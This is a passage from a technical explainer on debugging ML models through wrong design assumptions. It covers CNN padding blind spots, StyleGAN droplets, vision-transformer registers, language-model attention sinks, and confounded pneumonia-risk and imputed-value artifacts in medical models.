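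As a control, Alsallakh and colleagues retrained two of the ResNets on 226-pixel pictures. Accuracy did not rise further, which they took as evidence that the gain came from even padding rather than larger pictures. The control is weaker than it looks, because a width of 226 becomes 113 after the first halving, so the padding is uneven at only one of the five steps. The final feature maps are also 8×8 at both 225 and 226 pixels, but 7×7 at 224. Mishkin and colleagues found that larger maps in the deeper layers improve accuracy, and the control cannot rule out that larger maps caused the gain.

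Better evidence comes from runs that kept the images at 224 pixels and changed the padding. Circular padding, which fills each border with pixels from the opposite side, raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.93% to 70.28%. Partial convolution, which treats the padding as missing data and rescales the sum, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.15% to 76.61%. The final maps were 7×7 in all these runs, so their size can't explain the gains. But both changes also remove the zeros' effect on the other borders, so they don't isolate the effect of the unevenness.

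The case contains two diagnoses. The first, that zero padding caused the detector's blind spot, passes all four steps. The second, that uneven padding makes filters lopsided, is also well supported, because the lopsidedness disappears when the input size is 225 pixels. It is less certain how much the lopsidedness harms accuracy, and nobody tested the change of input size on the detector. After the switch to mirror padding, the detector still had difficulty at the right and bottom borders, which Alsallakh and colleagues attribute to its input size.

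Both are wrong design assumptions, since the code did what its authors intended. Training and inference can be up to 50% faster with zero padding than with other kinds. In *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025) still found lopsided filters in the standard ResNets that come with PyTorch's image library. They retrained a segmentation network, which assigns a category to every pixel, with partial convolution. After retraining, 98.06% of pixels kept their category when a picture was shifted, up from 95.42%, so the inconsistent share fell by more than half. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of this improvement, because accuracy, measured as the overlap between predicted and true regions, rose only from 60.5% to 60.7%.

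A lopsided average filter is not always a sign of a fault. The same paper found low symmetry in a VGG-16 network trained to count heads, although VGG-16 does not have this kind of uneven padding. Handwritten letters have many vertical strokes, so a network trained on them could also have good reason to learn lopsided filters.

### Testing detection by position

Testing the detection rate by position would have found the blind spot without an explanation method. Alsallakh and colleagues ran such a test when they placed a light at different positions. They also didn't need an explanation method to notice the first sign of trouble, a light missed between two frames.

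In *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks* (2020), Wloka and Tsotsos built a more general test for Mask R-CNN, a network that detects and outlines objects. They pasted 284 objects into 34 large background photographs, at four sizes from 40 to 144 pixels, to make 15,920 test images. From each image they cut 800×800-pixel crops that put the object at set distances from the border. Moving the crop instead of the object kept the object's immediate surroundings the same. Mask R-CNN did worse near the borders and worst in the corners, particularly with smaller objects. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) also reports that Mask R-CNN's accuracy fell for smaller objects near the edge, but not for objects that filled more than a quarter of the picture.

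Such a test shows where a detector fails, but several causes can produce the same result. Wloka and Tsotsos suspected padding, but also noted that objects rarely appear near the border in COCO, a standard collection of training photographs. *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection* (2023) reports that adding training examples in a neglected zone narrows the gap in performance. Aliasing may also be a cause. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) found large differences in precision after one-pixel shifts, and blurring the feature maps before shrinking them reduced the differences by about 30%.

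The feature maps suggested that the padding caused the blind spots. The lines appeared even on a blank picture, so nothing in the scene had produced them. They began in the outermost pixels of the second layer's map, and on a blank picture only the padding distinguishes those pixels from the rest. A shortage of training lights in the band would not explain the lines or why changing the padding brought the missing detections back.

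Somebody who already suspected the padding could have replaced it and rerun the position test without looking at feature maps. The uneven padding would have been much harder to guess. Alsallakh and colleagues found it because the lines differed from side to side, which led them to examine the filters. Now that the condition is known, a short script can check it from the layer sizes alone, before training.

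Averaging can dilute a flaw that affects only a few filters. Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues gave a segmentation network a blank input and found that most of the individual maps in one layer were constant, but several contained lines. They recommend looking at individual maps after the averages.

### Droplets in generated pictures

Feature maps also helped locate a fault in StyleGAN, an image generator known mainly for its realistic faces. Many of its pictures contained blemishes like water droplets. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) found that even when the droplet was hard to see in the finished picture, it was present in every feature map from a resolution of 64×64 upwards. They traced the droplets to a normalisation step that rescales each feature map separately to a standard mean and spread.

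They hypothesized that a droplet lets the network control the strength of the rest of the map despite this step. If a 64×64 map has positive and negative values of about 1 in size and one spike of 640, the spike raises the standard deviation from about 1 to about 10. Dividing by the standard deviation then shrinks the other values to about a tenth of their size. A larger spike would shrink them further.

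The droplets disappeared when Karras and colleagues removed the normalisation, and also when they replaced it with a step that rescales the filter weights according to the spread those weights should produce on average, without measuring the actual map. The usual score for generated faces, on which lower is better, barely changed, from 4.40 to 4.39, so it would not have revealed the fault. The repair confirms that the normalisation caused the droplets, but it is weaker evidence for what the spikes were doing. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) later attributed the blemishes to activations that the network's architecture selectively amplifies.

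## Stray high-attention patches in vision transformers

In vision transformers, a few patches of plain background develop very large activations, much like the few huge values in StyleGAN's feature maps that caused droplets in its pictures. These patches receive much of the network's attention and appear as bright spots in its heat maps. The spots helped researchers find a wrong design assumption, although work on language models suggests that the mechanism behind them may be partly useful.

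### Attention, softmax and the assumption about patches

A vision transformer represents each patch of a picture as a list of numbers called a token. It also adds a class token, which starts out the same for every picture and ends up summarising the whole picture. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately.

For attention, the layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each a list of $d$ numbers. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

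$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m} \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The formula on the left is the softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then computes the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by one more matrix and adds the result to token $i$. It does this several times in parallel with different matrices, and each copy is an attention head. An attention map shows the class token's weights as a grid over the picture.

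Each patch's token begins as a description of that patch, and every layer adds to the token. Programs that locate objects or label every pixel rely on the final token still describing the same patch. Training with a label for the whole picture does not enforce this, because any token can take in information from any other, and the training score is the same wherever the network stores that information.

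### Bright spots over plain background

DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, had such clean attention maps that a program called LOST could use its features to locate objects in unlabelled pictures. Its successor, DINOv2, was good at estimating depth and labelling pixels but did badly with LOST, which was the first sign of a problem. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) compared the attention maps and found isolated bright spots in DINOv2's, mostly over uniform background. They found such spots too in DeiT-III, trained on labels, and OpenCLIP, trained on pictures with text.

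The tokens at these spots had an unusually large norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squared numbers. In the largest DINOv2, most patch tokens had a final norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150, and these outliers were roughly ten times as large as the rest. They separated from the other tokens around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Only the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes had them. The image patches at these positions closely resembled their neighbours, so the network could discard their content without losing much information.

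Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and found outliers in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP as well. The small OpenCLIP had at least as many as a much larger version, so model size does not fully explain the outliers.

To find out what information the outliers contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models that each took a single token as input. Some were trained to predict local information, either the patch's position or its pixels, and others to predict the class of the whole image.

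| Test on the largest DINOv2 | Ordinary patch | Outlier | Class token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Position, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels, error (lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| Type of aircraft, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Model of car, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet class, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

The outliers had lost much of their local information and held far more information about the whole image than ordinary patches did, though on ImageNet the difference was small. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens for storage. They objected only to where the information is stored, because it overwrites the description of the patch.

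### Adding registers

Darcet and colleagues gave the network somewhere else to store this information by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input. The registers start with learned values that do not depend on the picture, and the network discards them at the end. They trained three kinds of model with and without registers, using the same recipe each time. With registers, the patch tokens no longer had outliers, and the large norms appeared in the registers instead. One register was enough to remove the spots, but they mostly used four, which added less than 2% to the computation.

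Each cell in the table below gives the result without registers, then the result with them. LOST's score is the percentage of images in which it correctly locates an object. Segmentation and depth estimation are dense-prediction tasks, in which the model makes a prediction for every pixel.

| Model | LOST, VOC 2007 | Segmentation, ADE20k | Depth error, NYUd | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
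| DeiT-III | 11.7 → 27.1 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 84.7 → 84.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 → 37.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 78.2 → 78.1 |
| DINOv2 | 35.3 → 55.4 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 84.3 → 84.8 |

A properly controlled experiment confirmed this diagnosis for DINOv2 and DeiT-III. The failure was easy to miss because it barely affects ImageNet accuracy. Even with registers, DINOv2 scores lower than the original DINO, which gets 61.9 on the same LOST test.

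OpenCLIP is the exception, because LOST did slightly worse with it after registers removed its spots. Darcet and colleagues found that the outliers were visible in OpenCLIP's queries and keys but not in its values, which were the features they had given to LOST. So a bright spot in an attention map doesn't always damage the features that another program uses.

The outliers also led them to a second fault. Counting outliers by position over many pictures revealed vertical stripes, much as averaging feature maps had revealed the padding lines. They traced the stripes to the original DINOv2 code, which shrank a 16×16 grid of learned position information to 7×7 during training without smoothing it first. This caused the same aliasing as shrinking a photograph without smoothing. Their own models, which included the smoothing, had no stripes but still had outliers, mainly near the borders.

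### A few neurons behind the outliers

Registers require training a model from scratch. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found a way to repair an already trained model by looking for the part of the network that creates the outliers. In a version of OpenCLIP, the norms jumped after the MLP of layer 6, and high attention followed immediately. Fewer than ten neurons (single activations inside the MLP) were consistently very active at the outlying patches.

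They tested whether these neurons cause the outliers. For each neuron, they copied its highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to the chosen patch, and so did the class token's attention. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when they used equally high activations.

The repair adds one extra token, filled with zeros, and moves the activations of these "register neurons" there without changing any weights. In DINOv2, LOST's score on VOC 2007 rose from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a model trained with registers. Segmentation rose from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as with trained registers, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%. Because the model was not retrained, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of two training runs. OpenCLIP again gained almost nothing on LOST (30.8 to 30.9).

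Deleting the outliers does not work, because the network has come to depend on having one somewhere. When Jiang, Dravid and colleagues set the register neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20%.

Another of their experiments shows that an outlier erases the patch beneath it. CLIP, a picture classifier, can mistake a labelled object for whatever is written on the label. In a set of about 1,000 pictures of labelled objects, the writing misled CLIP 50.5% of the time. Moving the outliers onto the writing reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as covering the writing in the picture (7.6%).

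Baxevanakis and colleagues found a patch in DINOv2-L that attracted high attention although its final token did not have a large norm. They concluded that high attention and a high norm are different things and that Darcet and colleagues had conflated them. But Jiang, Dravid and colleagues found that the largest norms in this model drop in the last layer, so they identified outliers one layer earlier. The last layer's attention depends on the tokens that enter it, so the patch could have had a large norm when it attracted attention and lost it by the time Baxevanakis and colleagues measured it.

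### What registers leave unrepaired

New designs now normally include registers. *ViT-5* (2026) describes an updated vision transformer with four registers in every model. But Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that the outliers are a late symptom of a more general problem.

They found the patch token most similar to the class token and checked whether that patch lay inside the box around the labelled object. In a vision transformer trained on labels, it did in 42.7% of pictures. Adding registers removed the large norms, but the score fell slightly, to 41.5%. OpenCLIP's score also fell with registers, from 39.8% to 37.6%. The original DINO has no outliers and still scored only 45.3%, so outliers cannot be the cause of the low scores. The low scores were also present from the start of training, whereas DINOv2's outliers appear much later.

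Shi and colleagues attribute these patches to what they call lazy aggregation. They argue that it occurs because the label doesn't indicate where the object is, most patches in many pictures are background, and attention lets background tokens absorb information about the object. They tested this by limiting attention to small windows. In a small model, the share of pictures with the most similar patch on the object rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. The rise supports their explanation, but the loss of accuracy makes small windows a poor fix. They propose building the class token from selected patches instead, and report improvements on 12 benchmarks.

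They also report much higher scores for ResNets, such as 68.4% for one trained on labels, but the comparison is uneven. A ResNet has no class token, so they used the average of its patches instead, and patches with strong activations will resemble an average that they dominate.

### The first token in a language model

Language models show a related pattern. Their tokens are words or pieces of words, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that beyond the first two layers of Llama-2-7B, the heads gave most of their attention to the first token, whatever that token was. They called such tokens attention sinks.

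This discovery also began with a failure, in a method for saving memory during long conversations. The method keeps the keys and values of only the latest tokens. When it kept the latest 1,024, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B (a measure of how badly it predicts a text) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the perplexity was 5.60, so the position of these tokens matters far more than their content.

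Softmax offers an explanation. Suppose a head compares a token with three others and finds nothing relevant, so that all three scores are 0. Since $e^0 = 1$, each gets a weight of one third, and the head adds an average of three irrelevant values to the token. The weights have to add up to 1, so the head can't give zero to everything. Now add a fourth token with a score of 5. Its weight is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 3} \approx \frac{148.4}{151.4} \approx 98\%$$

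and the other three share the remaining 2%. If the fourth token's value is close to zero, the head now adds almost nothing.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token, whose value vector has the smallest norm. An attention map of this head would usually make the first token look very important, even though the head is then adding almost nothing.

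Both patterns combine large activations with high attention. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2 the first token's norm jumps in the same layer where the sink appears. However, an outlying patch can attend to the entire picture, and probing recovered information about the entire picture from it, whereas the first token of a text can attend only to itself and so cannot store anything about what follows. The first token is also often a fixed start-of-text marker with no content to lose, so the harm that Darcet and colleagues found, a patch losing its own description, has no direct equivalent for such a token.

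The distinction is less clear for registers. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues found that spreading the outlying activations over several added tokens affected the other tokens in nearly the same way as putting them all in one. They suggest that the registers' main role may be to hold large activations, which is closer to a sink than to storage. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that researchers also still disagree about sinks in language models. Some think the model uses a sink to absorb unneeded attention, and others think it stores information there for later use. The second account can't apply to the first token, though it could apply to later sinks.

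### Whether the sink is a fault

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they prevent over-mixing. Every attention layer replaces part of a token with a weighted average of others. Over many layers and long texts, this averaging makes tokens more and more alike, until the model can no longer tell them apart. A head that attends to a nearly empty first token does no mixing.

They tested this on Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best". The change altered the other tokens much more when they had removed the start marker. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, they counted the heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average:

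| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

Small models trained for the study had almost no attention sinks when the training texts were 128 tokens long and many more when the texts were longer.

The Gemma test is the weaker part of this evidence, because removing something a model has always had will usually disturb it. In Barbero and colleagues' own training runs, for example, a model trained with the marker always in first place had a loss of 2.69, which rose to 7.56 without the marker. A model trained without that fixed marker reached 2.70. But the second model still formed sinks at whatever token came first in about 65% of its heads, so training seems to produce sinks readily.

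If heads need a way to do nothing, the builders can supply one. One proposal adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

With three scores of −5, the ordinary softmax gives each token a third of the attention, while this version gives all three together about 2%. It helped only partly in a small model that Xiao and colleagues trained, which still relied on several initial tokens. They had more success when they put a learned sink token at the start of every training text, because the model then needed only that token. Like a register, the sink token gives the attention a dedicated place to go but does not remove the sink.

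A gate comes closer to abolishing it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output $Y$ by numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token $X$:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

Here $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. A head can now reduce its output to near zero without a sink. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.026 to 5.761. Adding at least as many parameters in other ways helped much less.

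Much of that improvement evidently comes from something the gate does besides removing the sink, so it does not show that the sink was doing harm. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could not close, the first token still received 45.1% of the attention, but perplexity fell to 5.900, nearly half of the full gain. With a gate shared between heads, perplexity fell to 5.801 while the first token kept 30.1% of the attention.

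The gated models don't refute Barbero and colleagues either. A closed gate also prevents mixing, so the function may be necessary even if the sink is not. Repeating the changed-word experiment on a gated model would test this. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) limits its claim to softmax transformers, and its evidence comes from a particular kind of task. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the large activations reduce the diversity of what a model represents. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that many sink heads contribute little, even though a model can depend heavily on the first token itself.

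The best evidence that sinks do harm comes from texts longer than those in training. Qiu and colleagues trained an ordinary and a gated model on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. At that length, the models scored 79.5 and 79.8 on a test of long-text skills, so the sink did no obvious damage. When Qiu and colleagues extended both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the ordinary model scored 31.7 and the gated one 58.8. They suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the extension, but they offer no rigorous explanation. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the sink, because the gated model both adds a gate and lacks a sink. A model with the restricted gate, which keeps its sink, would be a suitable control.

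## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In a medical case from the 1990s, the builders made a wrong assumption about their labels, rather than about how a network handles its input, as in the image and language models. They wanted to know how dangerous pneumonia would be for a patient who stayed at home, but they trained their models on deaths among hospital patients. One model learned to rate pneumonia as less dangerous for patients with asthma.

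### The asthma rule

Researchers in Pittsburgh hoped to cut the cost of care by identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Each record contained 46 inputs, such as age, blood tests and other diseases, and showed whether the patient died in hospital. About 11% did.

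One method was a rule learner, a program that produces rules of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this outcome". For example, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) includes a rule that predicts low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner also produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general.

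Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. If doctors had used the rule to decide whom to send home, these patients would have lost the care that was protecting them.

The team's neural networks were its most accurate models, but it decided they were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted to a probability) instead. The team could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by removing that input from the networks, but it worried that they might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. If pregnant women also received more intensive care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight that a person could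 find and change.

Neither of the 1990s papers mentions the asthma rule, so the evidence for the story comes from the later account. But Rich Caruana took part in the original study, and he and his colleagues found the pattern again in the same data. Their statement that the neural networks had "certainly" learned the pattern is an inference. The team could have checked it by switching the asthma input from "no" to "yes" for some test patients and comparing the predictions.

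### Deaths in hospital and risk at home

Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They needed this assumption because their data contained no patients treated at home, and they noted that it would be unethical to choose at random who went to hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues list the same assumption as a limitation.

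If $x$ stands for a patient's inputs and $t$ for the treatment, the risk that a model learns from the records is

$$P(\text{death} \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\, P(\text{death} \mid x, t)$$

The model's predicted risk is an average over the treatments that similar patients actually received. The decision to send someone home depends on the risk of death if they are sent home, $P(\text{death} \mid x, t = \text{home})$, which these records cannot supply. As a hypothetical example, suppose asthma patients have a 20% risk of death on an ordinary ward and 7% in intensive care, while other patients have an 11% risk on an ordinary ward. If every asthma patient goes to intensive care and the others go to an ordinary ward, the records will show a death rate of 7% for asthma patients and 11% for the others, and an accurate model will rate asthma patients as lower risk.

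The test score could not reveal the problem, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same kind of care. Caruana notes in his slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that the test rewards a model for learning such patterns. He also says that the model would be good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the usual care, so the asthma pattern is not a fault for that purpose.

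### How to read an additive model

For the 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, which gives each input a curve of its own, and added terms for pairs of inputs. They call it a GA2M, for generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $p/(1-p)$ is the odds, and the left side is the log-odds. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the baseline, each $f_j$ is a curve for one input, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for two inputs. The curves come from many small decision trees that each use only one input, so they can have sudden steps. After fitting the curves, the software ranks all 1,035 pairs of inputs by how well they account for the remaining error. This model includes ten of those pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

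A reader can make a prediction by hand by adding up the heights of the curves at the patient's values. The curve for age is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. Leaving aside the pairwise terms for age, if two patients aged 40 and 86 are otherwise alike, their scores differ by 0.62, so the older one has $e^{0.62} \approx 1.86$ times the odds of dying.

A term of −0.4 multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$. This lowers a 10% risk to 6.9% (the odds fall from 0.111 to 0.074) and a 50% risk to 40%. The value −0.4 is illustrative, because Caruana and colleagues show the asthma score only on a graph.

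The score is relative to the average patient, because the software shifts every curve until its average over the training data is zero. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma and their score is −0.40. Everyone else would then have a score of about +0.04, so the difference between patients with and without asthma is −0.44, which multiplies the odds by 0.64.

A neural network has no such curves, so its builders would need an approximation, such as Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs.

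### Accuracy and other suspicious terms

The pairwise model was also at least as accurate as the less readable models on this data. The table reports the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Chang, Tan and colleagues later ran similar models on the same 14,199 patients, with five random splits into training and test data (*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, 2020).

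| Model | Caruana and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.837 |
| Additive model, curves from trees | 0.854 | 0.853 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | – |
| Additive model, smooth curves | – | 0.852 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.845 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.848 |

In Chang and colleagues' runs, each model's results varied between splits with a standard deviation of 0.005 to 0.008, so most of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues say the original networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this data, which would put them roughly level with the pairwise model.

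Like asthma, a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Caruana's 2022 slides give heart disease and an obstructed airway as further examples. The rule learner had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, according to a talk abstract published by AAAS, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. A person can therefore read every rule in a model and still miss a pattern in the data that the model didn't learn.

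Caruana and colleagues propose that an expert either delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They would do the same for chest pain and lung disease if further investigation confirmed their suspicion.

### Missing values that appear in the curves

The same pneumonia model had an odd curve for heart rate, caused by the preprocessing. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the curve was flat at +0.22 between 38 and 125 beats per minute, which includes every normal heart rate, and that its lowest point was −0.04 at a heart rate of zero. No patient in the data had a recorded rate between 38 and 125. The database had coded 91% of patients as zero, and most of them presumably had normal heart rates.

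This is harmless as long as every hospital codes its data the same way. If a hospital enters real heart rates, a patient with a normal rate of 80 gets a score of +0.22 instead of −0.04, and the predicted odds of death are 30% too high. Chen and colleagues repaired the curve without retraining by lowering the flat stretch to about the level of the score at zero. They say that earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem. Cooper and colleagues had, however, explained in a 1997 footnote that the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero, and the curve showed how that coding would affect a prediction.

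A second case comes from MIMIC-II, a collection of intensive care records. One input is the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. A healthy patient has a ratio near 1,000, and the risk of death should rise steadily as the ratio falls. Chen and colleagues found that the predicted risk dropped sharply at about 323, where it was much lower than at slightly higher or lower ratios.

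The ratio was missing for 60% of patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average of the other 40%, which was 323.6. Doctors often skip the measurement when a patient seems to be breathing well, so most of the patients recorded at that value were fairly healthy. The few whose measured ratio was about 323 were less healthy, but the model gives both groups the same low score. Its overall accuracy hardly drops, because it is right about the much larger group.

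Editing the curve can't repair this model, because no single height at 323 is right for both groups. Chen and colleagues recommend marking missing values with a number that no patient could have, such as −1, so that the model scores them separately. They don't report in their main text how a model retrained this way performed. Still, the evidence is stronger for this diagnosis than for the asthma explanation, because anyone with the data can confirm that the drop is at the average and that 60% of patients have exactly that value. Counting the most common value in each column would also have revealed the filled-in values, though not their effect on predictions.

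Chen and colleagues also built an automatic detector for such drops. It measures how sharply a curve bends at each step. If the steps are equally wide, the bend at step $k$ is proportional to

$$f_{k+1} - 2f_k + f_{k-1}$$

This value is zero for a straight slope with heights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and 1.2 for a drop with heights 0.1, −0.5 and 0.1. The detector flags an input if the step containing the input's average is among the most extreme 5% or so of all steps. It flagged 4 of the 13 continuous inputs in MIMIC-II, including one whose drop Chen and colleagues had missed when checking by eye. They had no independent record of which filled-in values were harmful, so they could not measure how often the detector was wrong.

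More complex ways of filling in missing values may cause more harm, and the harm may be harder to spot. Chen and colleagues tried two methods that estimate each missing value from the patient's other values or from similar patients. Both filled in P/F ratios well below 1,000, which lowered the predicted risk for many patients who really did have poor lung function. The distortion affected ratios from 0 to 800 instead of one narrow range. This criticism assumes that the missing ratios were close to 1,000, which nobody can check because they weren't measured. *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (2024), which surveyed clinicians, also recommends relying less on filled-in values and using models that accept missing ones.

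### Different curves from equally accurate models

An additive model's curves show exactly how that model makes its predictions. They describe the data less reliably, because another additive model may fit the data equally well with different curves.

Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of model on MIMIC-II. A model built from trees showed the drop in the P/F curve, but one built from splines, which are smooth curves, could not bend sharply enough to show it. The spline model's curve was distorted between 300 and 600, and it underestimated the risk for patients in that range. The AUC was 0.834 for the trees and 0.828 for the splines, a difference smaller than the variation between splits of the data. Someone who chose the spline model would have seen no sign of the fault in the data.

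Trees can also produce steps that are not in the data. In the tree model, the risk dips when systolic blood pressure reaches about 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds, much like the explanation for asthma. But when they replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones generated from smooth curves, the tree models still showed abrupt changes at 175 and 225. The method could therefore have caused at least part of the dips in the original curve.

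Models also differ in how they divide a pattern among related inputs. Chang and colleagues compared two tree-based models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. At each training step, one updated the curve for whichever input reduced the error most, while the other updated the curves in turn. Race had almost no effect in the first model and a much larger effect in the second, although their AUCs were similar (0.745 and 0.743). In the first model, the curves for stronger inputs related to race probably included its effect. A pneumonia model trained the first way might have a nearly flat curve for asthma, with the same pattern appearing in the term for chronic lung disease instead.

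### What remains after deleting the asthma term

Related inputs also make the proposed repair less effective. Caruana and colleagues warn that if someone removes an input and retrains the model, the curves for the remaining inputs can change to compensate for the missing one.

In the pneumonia data, they could make up for asthma completely. Ten diseases, including asthma, have a column each, and another column gives the number of these diseases that the patient has. Let $a$ be 1 for a patient with asthma and 0 otherwise, let $d_1, \dots, d_9$ do the same for the other nine diseases, and let $n$ be the number of diseases. Then $a = n - \sum_k d_k$, and an asthma term of −0.4 is equal to

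$$-0.4\,a = -0.4\,n + 0.4\sum_{k=1}^{9} d_k$$

A model without the asthma column can therefore make exactly the same predictions, by subtracting 0.4 for every disease in the count and adding 0.4 back for each of the other nine diseases. Training might not reach this exact solution, but it favors moves towards it, because capturing the asthma pattern improves the fit. The new model would have no asthma term for a doctor to object to.

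Deleting the term from a finished model, without retraining, avoids this problem. However, inputs such as wheezing and chronic lung disease may already carry part of the pattern, and that part stays. Deleting the term also gives asthma a score of zero, which treats it as harmless, whereas Caruana and colleagues believe that asthma patients would be at much higher risk outside hospital. An expert who redraws the term has to choose a positive score, but can't determine the right one from data on hospital patients. The usual test can't confirm the repair either, because the test patients follow the same pattern and a repaired model may well perform slightly worse on them.

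### Whether anyone tested the treatment explanation

The model shows that asthma is associated with fewer deaths, but not why. The explanation about intensive care came from people who knew how hospitals treat asthma. Caruana and colleagues give no figures to support it, such as how many of the asthma patients went to intensive care or how many of those died.

Other causes would produce the same curve. In his 2017 slides *Transparent ML*, Caruana adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Doctors may also admit asthma patients with milder pneumonia as a precaution, in which case the asthma patients in the data were less ill on arrival. Some of their lower risk might then remain at home, but if intensive care kept them alive, sending them home could kill them.

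To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know what treatment each patient received and how ill the patient was on arrival. The 46 inputs describe the patient's condition in the first 48 hours but leave out the treatment. Cooper and colleagues planned to use a second dataset that included patients treated at home. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) derived a risk score from the same 14,199 patients and checked it on 38,039 other hospital patients and on a group of 2,287 that included some treated at home. It did not test why asthma looked protective, and apparently nobody has published a direct test of the treatment explanation.

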